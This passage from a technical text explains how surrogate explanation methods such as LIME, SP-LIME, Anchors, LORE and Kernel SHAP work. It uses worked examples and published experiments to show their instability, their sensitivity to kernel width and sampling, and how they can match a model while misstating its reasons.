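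3. Run the target model on every copy and record its output, usually the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K of the simplified features, and show the user its coefficients.

Step 2 never adds words, so any word missing from the original stays missing in every copy. LIME therefore holds some features constant and varies the rest, much as Craven had suggested.

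The function that sets the weights in step 4 is the proximity kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and D is the distance between them. The width σ determines how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of word counts. For images, they used straight-line distance.

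In its general form, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how poorly g approximates the target model f near x. For linear explanations, it is the weighted squared error, Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the simplified description of z. The second term, Ω, measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues rule out linear models with more than K features by setting Ω to infinity for them.

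Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K features with the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen features by least squares.

The right K depends on the reader. The companion paper cites Freitas, who described one user overwhelmed by 41 rules and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

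Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation in some experiments. TREPAN needs up to 630,000 queries for its largest tree, enough for 42 explanations of that size.

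Ribeiro and colleagues also described two situations in which LIME can't explain a prediction well. First, the simplified features may not capture what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can show that the colour was the reason. Second, the model may be highly nonlinear even near the input. A poor fit on the altered copies can reveal this, and they suggested showing users the quality of the fit.

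The sentence "This is not bad." is a mild example of the second problem. In the companion paper, LIME explains why a neural network classified it as positive by giving positive coefficients to both "not" and "bad". Only the combination is positive, but a linear model can't express that, so a reader might conclude that the network treats "bad" as a positive word.

### What the proximity kernel does

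The five-input network shows how much depends on the kernel. Suppose that the altered copies are all 32 possible inputs, each appearing equally often, and that we fit a linear model with a constant term. (The formula in the LIME paper has no constant, but the fit here needs one.)

Without a kernel, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. The network assigns 8 of the 16 inputs with x1 on to class y, and none of the 16 with x1 off, so the coefficient of x1 is 0.5. For x2, the counts are 6 of 16 and 2 of 16, which gives 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for x3, 0 for x4 and −0.25 for x5.

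This calculation never uses the input we wanted to explain, so the coefficients are the same for every input, and we have fitted a global surrogate. With its constant of −0.125, the surrogate gives a value above 0.5 for exactly the 8 inputs that the network assigns to y. But its coefficients don't show which features matter most for a particular input.

The next step is to add the kernel. With straight-line distance, D² is the number of features on which two inputs differ. If σ² is 0.455, each difference divides the weight by 9. The table gives the coefficients for three inputs, each identified by the features that are on.

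| Feature | No kernel, any input | x1, x2, x3 on | x1, x2 on | x2, x3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| x3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x5 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.74 | −0.02 |

The network assigns the first two inputs to y. When only x1 and x2 are on, turning x2 off or x5 on would change the class, so both features get large coefficients. When x3 is also on, the input meets one more condition than it needs. No single change to x2, x3 or x5 would change the class, so their coefficients are small. The third input is outside y only because x1 is off, and x1 gets nearly all the weight.

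Since all three fits use the same 32 inputs and outputs, the kernel alone accounts for the differences. (With text, LIME also stays close to the original by never adding words.)

The result also depends on the kernel width σ. With a very wide kernel, the coefficients approach those in the "no kernel" column. With a very narrow one, only inputs that differ from the original in one feature have much weight. For the input with x1, x2 and x3 on, the coefficient of x1 then approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which is the same mistake as ignoring one feature at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME's parameters by cross-validation in their experiments with product reviews, but gave no general rule for choosing σ.

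### Choosing examples to represent the whole model

A user can't judge from a single explanation whether to trust the model in general. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure, SP-LIME, that picks a few predictions to show together. The user sets B, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

SP-LIME first explains every available input. It then gives each feature j an importance,

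I_j = √(Σ_i |w_ij|),

where w_ij is the coefficient of feature j in the explanation of input i. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage, then keeps adding the one that raises coverage most.

Suppose there are four film reviews and all non-zero coefficients are 1. The explanations of the first two reviews use "bad" and "plot", the third uses "bad" and "acting", and the fourth uses "boring" and "slow". The importance of "bad" is √3 = 1.73, "plot" is √2 = 1.41, and each other word is 1. SP-LIME picks the first review, with a coverage of 3.15. The second review would then add nothing and the third would add 1, so SP-LIME next picks the fourth, which adds 2.

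Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum coverage. The guarantee applies only to how many important features the reader sees. Unlike a tree, a set of separate explanations doesn't show how its parts fit together. According to the companion paper, the explanations may even seem to contradict one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different cases.

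### Did the explanations help?

To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that they could read directly and that used at most ten words to classify any product review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words each model used, for both kinds of model and for both book and DVD reviews.

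A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did substantially worse on the decision trees. Removing one word from a review often doesn't change a tree's answer. The result is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models. The experiment doesn't test whether the coefficients are right, or how well LIME works on the complicated models that people most need explained.

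They also simulated users who had to choose between two random forests. Ten artificial words were more common in one class than the other in the training and validation data, but not in the test data. The two forests in each pair had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other, but their test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Across 800 runs, simulated users who distrusted the artificial words chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method.

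The experiments with people used a well-known collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier got 94.0% of the test posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and tested both on web pages about the two subjects:

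| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts (%) | Accuracy on web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

The web pages were split evenly between the two classes, so the original classifier did only slightly better than guessing. Someone who chose a classifier by its test accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the wrong one.

For each explanation method, 100 people recruited online who weren't experts in machine learning looked at explanations of six documents, each up to six words long, and said which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. They did well with every method, and best with LIME when SP-LIME chose the documents.

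In another experiment, people improved the original classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it separately for each of the first ten people. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, producing 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants didn't know these pages existed. Each round averaged 3.6 minutes. With examples chosen by SP-LIME, people removed about 200 words along each path, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those.

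In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations:

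| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect was large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also tested only a fault that highlighted patches can show clearly, unlike a dependence on sepia tones. And because every student saw a bad classifier, the results can't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one.

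### What Anchors, LORE and Kernel SHAP changed

Later methods kept LIME's focus on one prediction but replaced the linear model, the way of choosing inputs, or the kernel.

**Anchors** replaced the linear model with an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented the first version, called aLIME, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). They asked whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do, and distinguished coverage (how often people think they can), precision (how often they are then right) and effort. A rule includes the conditions under which it applies, while a linear explanation doesn't show how far from the original input it still holds. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines an anchor as a rule that fixes a prediction well enough that changes to the other features don't affect it.

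For the input with only x1 and x2 on, one candidate is "if x1 and x2, then y". It covers 8 of the 32 inputs and is right for 6 of them, a precision of 75%. Adding "not x5" raises the precision to 100% but halves the coverage. The longer rule is one of the three that describe this network exactly, and is the kind researchers were already looking for in the 1980s. Anchors has fewer candidates to search because the rule must cover one given input, so each feature can appear in only one form. It also requires only that a rule be very likely to hold, so it needs no proof.

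LORE, described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), is the closest of the three to TREPAN. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial inputs near the one to be explained and explore the boundary between the classes. The black box labels these inputs, and LORE fits a decision tree to them. LIME's general formula also allowed for trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues left them for future work.

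LORE explains a prediction with a rule and counterfactuals. The rule describes the path that the input takes from the root of LORE's tree to a leaf, so the user doesn't have to read the whole tree. The counterfactuals are small changes to the input that would reverse the decision. For the input with x1 and x2 on, they include switching x2 off and switching x5 on.

A path may also include conditions that the prediction doesn't need. If the tree tests x1, x2, x3 and x5 in that order, the rule is "if x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x5, then y". If it tests x5 before x3, it can stop after three tests, and the rule omits "not x3". *Open the Black Box* describes the rules from Anchors and LORE as easier to follow than LIME's explanations, but it comes from the group that developed LORE.

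**Kernel SHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, kept the linear model but changed the kernel so that the coefficients become Shapley values. (Ribeiro and colleagues had thanked Lundberg in the LIME paper.) Each altered copy keeps the original values of k out of M features and takes the rest from other data. Its weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)].

For five features, the weight is 0.2 when k is 1 or 4, and 0.067 when k is 2 or 3. A copy that keeps only one of the original values therefore counts as much as a copy that changes only one, so this kernel no longer measures closeness. The explanation is still specific to one input because the linear model's features record which of that input's values each copy has kept. The formula gives an infinite weight when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the average output exactly at 0 and the actual output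 exactly at M.

If we use all the subsets and make all 32 inputs equally likely, Kernel SHAP gives the same contributions as before for the input with x1, x2 and x3 on, which are 0.406 for x1 and 0.115 each for x2, x3 and x5. So Kernel SHAP is another way to calculate what Štrumbelj and Kononenko had estimated from random orders. It has no width σ to choose and no limit on the number of features.

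Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy four conditions. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual and the average output. Features with identical effects get equal contributions, and features with no effect get zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models. These conditions concern how to divide one output among the features, and they don't guarantee that the linear model predicts the target's outputs for similar inputs.

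### TREPAN and LIME side by side

The figures for TREPAN in this table are for the version in Craven's thesis, and those for LIME come from the 2016 paper.

| | TREPAN | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole model | One prediction, or a selection of predictions with SP-LIME |
| Inputs queried | Training examples and new cases drawn from estimated feature distributions | Copies of one input with parts removed, weighted by closeness |
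| Number of queries | At most about 630,000 per tree | 5,000 to 15,000 per prediction |
| Answer used | The class | Usually the probability of a class |
| Form | A decision tree with m-of-n tests | A list of simplified features with coefficients |
| Limit on size | Number of internal nodes | Number of features, K |
| Check on fidelity | Agreement with the target on held-out cases | Weighted error on the altered copies |
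| Guarantee | None that the tree is close to the best of its size | None that the linear model fits well near the input; SP-LIME reaches at least 63% of the best coverage |

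## How much does a surrogate depend on the inputs used to fit it?

A surrogate learns the target model's outputs only on the inputs used to fit it, so different inputs can produce a different explanation of the same model. Artificial inputs lowered the fidelity of TREPAN's trees on the telephone task. LIME relies on artificial inputs even more heavily, because the altered copies it sends to the model are all artificial.

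### Inputs that never occur

Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan from two yes/no features, "employed" and "receives a salary". In the training data, half the applicants have both and half have neither. The model outputs 0.6 for applicants with both and 0.4 for those with neither. The training data doesn't determine its output for applicants with only one. Suppose it outputs 1 for someone with a job but no salary, and 0 for someone with a salary but no job.

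A method that varies the two features independently will produce all four combinations equally often. In a linear surrogate, the coefficient of "employed" is then the average output with that feature on minus the average with it off:

(0.6 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6.

The same calculation for "receives a salary" gives (0.6 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0.4)/2 = −0.4. A reader would conclude that a salary lowers an applicant's score, although the model scores every real applicant with a salary higher than any real applicant without one.

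The model's outputs for real applicants determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Its outputs for the impossible applicants determine the difference, which is 1 − 0 = 1. Swapping those two outputs would swap the coefficients without changing any real applicant's score. Changing the kernel width would not change the coefficients, because the surrogate already matches the model exactly on all four combinations.

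KernelSHAP has the same problem even with real background data, because it combines some of the applicant's values with other people's. For an applicant with both features, it assigns a contribution of 0.3 to the job and −0.2 to the salary.

These explanations are correct in one sense, because the model would respond this way to a mixed application. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues' distinction between explanations that are true to the model and explanations that are true to the data. An engineer checking how the model handles badly completed forms needs an explanation that covers mixed applications, but an applicant doesn't.

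With more features, impossible cases can easily outnumber possible ones. If ten features form five pairs like this one, only 1 in 32 independently drawn combinations could occur, so about 97% of the surrogate's data would be impossible cases.

LIME's standard code for tabular data draws each feature independently, even when the features are closely related in the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). In Patel's example from US census data, LIME can create people with two occupations or none if each occupation has its own yes/no column. Storing occupation as a single feature prevents this, but LIME still draws the occupation without regard to the person's age or education.

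*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) used a statistical test to compare LIME's altered copies with training data and found significant differences. In some cases, fidelity was lower when the differences were larger.

The problem is clearest with images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME on 200 photographs, using 500 partly greyed-out copies of each. The network's top predictions for these 100,000 copies were concentrated in a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". LIME would therefore base its explanation of why a network recognised a dog largely on how the network responds to pictures it classifies as puzzles.

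### How the kernel width can erase a feature

Even when the features are independent, the coefficients depend on LIME's settings. For tables of numbers, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default quartiles. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it. The surrogate is fitted only on whether each value lies in the same bin as the original.

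Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. They assumed that the target is itself a weighted sum, a_1·x_1 + … + a_d·x_d + b, and that each feature j follows a normal distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ. They gave a copy x the weight exp(−‖x − ξ‖² / 2ν²), where ξ is the original input and ν is the kernel width. The coefficient of feature j then approaches

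β_j = −a_j · θ_j / [α_j(1 − α_j)].

Here α_j is the weighted share of copies that fall in the original's bin for feature j, and θ_j depends on where the edges of that bin lie. The formula is easier to understand in an equivalent form:

β_j = a_j · (M_in − M_out),

where M_in is the weighted average of feature j among the copies inside the bin, and M_out is the average among those outside.

Each coefficient is therefore proportional to a_j, the rate at which the target's output changes with that feature (its partial derivative), so a feature that doesn't affect the output correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But the factor M_in − M_out differs between features, so the coefficients can't be compared directly. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a target that takes ten features and computes 10·x_1 − 10·x_2. With a kernel width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features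 matter equally.

The factor can also be zero. The weighted copies centre on a point between the average of the data and the original input:

(ν²μ_j + σ²ξ_j) / (ν² + σ²).

A narrow kernel moves this point towards the original, and a wide one moves it towards the average. If the point lands in the middle of the bin, M_in equals M_out and the feature drops out of the explanation. In the ten-feature example, this happened to x_2 at a width of 0.53, while x_1 kept a non-zero coefficient.

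To see how strong the effect can be, take a feature with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a true slope of 10. If its value in the original input is 0.5, it lies in the quartile from 0 to about 0.67. The formula gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| Very wide | 4.3 |

At a width of 0.5, even the sign is wrong.

The standard code uses a slightly different kernel, which counts the features that have moved to another bin instead of measuring distances. In their follow-up paper, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficients of a linear target then depend on the number of bins but not on the kernel width. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the original value is just above 0. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The original value is in the third bin, whose average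 is 3.3 above the average of the other three, so the coefficient is 3.3 times the true slope. With five bins, the original value is in the middle bin. The average is 0 both in that bin and across the others, so the coefficient is zero whatever the true slope. In their experiment, changing from four bins to five brought the coefficients of all ten features close to zero.

For nonlinear targets, the width matters again. With a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width increased.

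Very narrow kernels cause a different problem, even though LIME assumes that a model is simpler near the input being explained. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's prediction for one wine at several kernel widths. At 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, because nearly all the weight was on the original input and a single point can't determine a slope. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

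*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, a convention not derived from any theory. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the width as hard to set, particularly with many features.

### Repeated runs of the same method

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. To measure this variation, Zhengze Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on breast-cancer data with 30 features and ran LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

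They also measured the overlap between runs by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two five-feature lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, while lists with only two in common score 2/8, or 0.25. Over 20 runs on a breast-cancer patient, the average for the top five features was 0.59. The same two features ranked highest in every run, but the same one came first in only 61% of comparisons between two runs.

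The results were much worse for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 measurements, where LIME selects from 600 features. The average overlap between runs in the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs would typically share no more than about two of the five.

The problem remains in more recent tests, but its severity varies a lot between tasks. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports an overlap of 0.79 for standard LIME on one neural network and 0.87 on another type of model. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), ten runs of LIME gave very consistent explanations for a system that detects faults in energy equipment. Explanations of a neural network that predicts energy use varied more, especially for buildings near the boundary between two types.

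Patel's experiment shows why measuring this noise is important. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 120 people. Each LIME explanation used 5,000 altered copies. Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of an age band, in six different ways, and explained the same forest's predictions again. Only two of the six versions changed the weight LIME gave to age by more than it varied between ordinary repeated runs. Without the repeated runs, one could easily have mistaken the other four changes for effects of the rounding. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Even so, rounding the ages usually left the three most important features unchanged.

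KernelSHAP isn't always stable either. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the input fixed and changed only the random seed that selects 100 background cases. In one example, where the model confidently rejected a loan application, the top three reasons in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Patel found KernelSHAP fairly consistent, probably because Patel's repeated runs changed which combinations of features it tried and not the background cases.

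How much the choice of inputs matters depends on what it is compared with. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a variance of 0.007 between runs of KernelSHAP on one model, but 0.145 between different models trained on the same task. But Hwang and colleagues found that, on their larger data sets, changing the background cases altered the explanations more than retraining the model did. The comparisons differ, since retraining the same kind of model is a smaller change than replacing a tree-based model with a linear one.

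### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They were mostly concerned about differences in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all thought the numerical values from different methods weren't comparable.

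Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four data sets. They used either enough samples for the explanations to stop changing noticeably or far more than earlier work recommended, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the disagreement among the methods.

- For a neural network that predicts criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders.
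- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. That is about one word per article.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well. They shared about 95% of the most important patches, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.90. But two gradient-based methods that rank single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

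Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, gave x1 different numbers in the five-input network because they measure different things. But users often don't know which measure they need.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for choosing one were the theory behind the method or how recent it was (33%) and that the explanation matched the participant's intuition better (32%). Relying on intuition is risky when the aim is to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected, such as recognising wolves by the snow. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested settling them by measuring fidelity or something similar.

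### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to make LIME more stable is to use more altered copies. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, decides how many it needs. LIME builds its list by repeatedly adding the feature most closely correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Before adding one, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably lead again in a new run. Its lead over the runner-up has to exceed

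z · √(2s²/n),

where n is the number of copies, s² is the estimated variance of the lead for a single copy, and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The factor of 2 allows for random error in both the current run and the new one. If the lead is only half as large as the test requires, S-LIME quadruples the number of copies and starts again.

This raised the overlap of the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85 for the breast-cancer patient, and from 0.26 to 1.00 and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the two sepsis patients. It also required more queries, up to a limit of 10,000 for the first task and 100,000 for the second. A limit is necessary because no number of copies can settle the order of two equally important features. According to *BayLIME* (2020), queries to the target already account for most of the time an explanation takes. *Green LIME* (2025) therefore plans the queries as a designed experiment,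 instead of drawing them at random, to get more information from fewer queries.

More copies reduce random error but not the errors caused by impossible inputs. In the loan example, the salary coefficient would still be −0.4 after a million queries.

Drawing the inputs from a learned model of the data addresses that problem directly. For images, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* introduces LIME-G, which uses a generative model to fill removed patches with plausible content instead of grey. With these fills, the network's answers were spread almost evenly over the classes shown, and the explanations changed much less when the researchers divided the images into a different number of patches. For tables, *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) reports that better data generators make LIME and SHAP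 more robust, but that the result depends on the choice of generator. Training the generator requires access to suitable data, and the generator's mistakes become part of the explanation.

Realistic inputs also limit what an explanation can show. A perfect generator would never produce an applicant with a job but no salary, so the surrogate could show only that the two coefficients add up to 0.2, not which of the two features the model uses.

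Gaudel and colleagues instead changed how LIME keeps its copies close to the original input. Their s-LIME (a different method from S-LIME) draws all the copies from a small region around the input and weights them equally. For smooth models, the coefficients approach the gradient as the region shrinks, instead of collapsing to zero. But the method needs features that can change by small amounts, so it doesn't work for text. It also gives coefficients of zero for random forests if the region is very small, because a forest's output is constant between its thresholds.

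DLIME removes the randomness by using training cases near the input instead of random copies, so repeated runs always give the same result. This requires access to the training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be poor where there are few training cases. The comparison in *ITL-LIME* supports this concern. DLIME's explanations overlapped perfectly between runs but were less faithful than those of ITL-LIME, which adds real cases from a related data set. ITL-LIME's explanations also overlapped perfectly, compared with an overlap of 0.97 for S-LIME on the same neural network. Perfect repeatability is weak evidence of quality, though, since fixing the random seed also makes ordinary LIME perfectly repeatable.

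SHAP has a similar trade-off. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data by cluster centres made explanations more stable, but could move them far from those based on the full training set. A more advanced method of selecting real background cases left the rankings about as unstable as random selection did. They recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. Several runs would show how wide that range is, but one run of KernelSHAP on 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

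These repairs don't show whether the surrogate is faithful on real inputs. LIME usually measures its fit on the same kind of artificial copies it learned from, and in Patel's experiment this measure hardly changed even when the explanations did. A better test is to compare the surrogate with the target on real cases that neither the surrogate nor its data generator has used. For a global surrogate such as TREPAN's tree, this requires only some held-out data, but a local surrogate may have almost no suitable cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 held-out patients and counts a patient as similar to the one being explained if both fall in the same quartile on each of five independent measurements. It can expect about one similar patient, since 1,000 / 4⁵ is about 0.98. A looser definition of "similar" would supply more patients but make the test less local.

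A surrogate can score perfectly on this test and still have misleading coefficients, as in the loan example. Like the model, that surrogate predicts 0.6 for every real applicant with a job and a salary and 0.4 for every one with neither.

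## Can a surrogate agree with the model and still misstate its reasons?

It can, because fidelity compares only the answers of the two models and ignores how they reach them. Suppose a bank's model rejects every loan applicant who has missed a payment in the past year and accepts everyone else. Most people who miss payments are also overdrawn, and someone explains the model with a surrogate that rejects exactly those applicants who are overdrawn. For 1,000 applicants, the results might look like this:

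| Missed a payment | Overdrawn | Applicants | Target model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 475 | Reject | Reject |
| No | No | 475 | Accept | Accept |
| Yes | No | 25 | Reject | Accept |
| No | Yes | 25 | Accept | Reject |

The models agree on 950 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. But its reason is wrong for all 1,000, because overdrafts have no effect on the target.

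A rejected applicant who trusts the surrogate might pay off an overdraft and apply again. The surrogate would then predict "accept", but the target would still reject the application. If all 475 people with both problems did this, the surrogate would be wrong about every one of them.

The surrogate's fidelity is the share of applicants for whom the two features agree, so the surrogate also fails when they stop agreeing. Suppose the bank starts lending to students, and the features agree for only half of them but still agree for 95% of other applicants. If students make up 40% of all applicants, fidelity falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, although neither model has changed.

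If the data include both features, a tree-learning program will choose missed payments, which gives 100% fidelity. It can choose the wrong feature if the right one is missing from its inputs, or if the target combines many features and a small tree has room only for a rough substitute. If two features agree on every real case, like the job and the salary in the earlier loan example, real data can't show which one the target uses. Changing one feature at a time would show which, but may require unrealistic inputs.

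Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found a milder case of models agreeing for different reasons. They trained ten kinds of model to tell from a US health survey whether a person had ever had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a learned curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each feature matters. Its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of XGBoost, an opaque model built from many trees. But when XGBoost's features were ranked by importance using a version of SHAP for trees, about 6% of feature pairs were in the opposite order from the EBM's ranking.

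They also applied explanation methods to the EBM itself, where the right ranking is known. KernelSHAP put about 6.5% of the pairs in the wrong order when it used 500 samples. LIME got about 19% wrong however many samples it used, and only about six of its ten strongest features were among the true ten. Some of this difference may arise because LIME's coefficients don't measure quite the same thing as the EBM's importances.

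### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that matches its original on familiar data also matches it on new kinds of data. They used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in which attention determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier ones. The network calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and a list called a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets.

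Researchers often study attention by reducing these lists to the few dimensions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this using 1,000 training sequences, put the reduced lists back into the network, and checked whether its predictions stayed the same. This tests fidelity, but the simplified model keeps the rest of the original network, so it is much closer to its target than a separate tree would be.

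The first task was to close brackets correctly. The "sentences" were sequences such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 of these sentences and tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners. The original networks were perfect on new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On sentences with deeper nesting than in training, they got about 75% right.

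With the keys and queries reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model still made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but it differed considerably from the original on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network generalised worse than it did.

To close a bracket, the network has to keep track of depth so it can find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The simplified model distinguished odd depths from even ones but blurred finer differences, so it might confuse depth 3 with depth 5. This rarely changed the answer in the easier, familiar sentences.

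Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the single best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original network well on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a reader relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy there.

They then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That component seems to copy earlier text, which requires more precision than predicting a space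 or a common keyword. Agreement was no lower than usual on Java functions with deeper nesting.

Part of the explanation may be that the simplification was fitted only to familiar data, in which case adding new kinds of data would help. But a method that keeps only the largest variation in the network's numbers will also drop features that account for little of that variation, even if they are important for unfamiliar cases. The experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

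Fidelity can also rise on new data. Craven's elevator tree matched its network slightly better under traffic that was absent from its training data. Readers can't predict from a single fidelity figure whether fidelity will rise or fall under new conditions, so anyone who wants to use a surrogate there has to measure its fidelity under those conditions.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

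Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can read from the start. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation that always matched the black box would be equal to it, so one could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If people can't tell whether a given explanation is right, they can't trust it, or the black box either.
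3. Even an explanation that nearly always matches may use completely different features.
4. An interpretable model trained directly on the data is often just as accurate.

The claim about perfect explanations holds if the match covers every possible input. Vidal and Schiffer's exact trees are an example, because a small one can replace the ensemble it came from. A perfect match on real cases is not enough, because if missed payments and overdrafts always occurred together, the bank's surrogate would have 100% fidelity and still give the wrong reason.

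The claim about trust is less convincing. A user who can run both models knows whether they agree on a particular case, and can ignore the surrogate when they don't. A bad explanation also doesn't show that the model is bad, since the model may do well on independent tests. But checking for agreement would catch the surrogate's errors for only 50 of the 1,000 loan applicants. For the other 950, the surrogate would match the model's answer but give the wrong reason for it.

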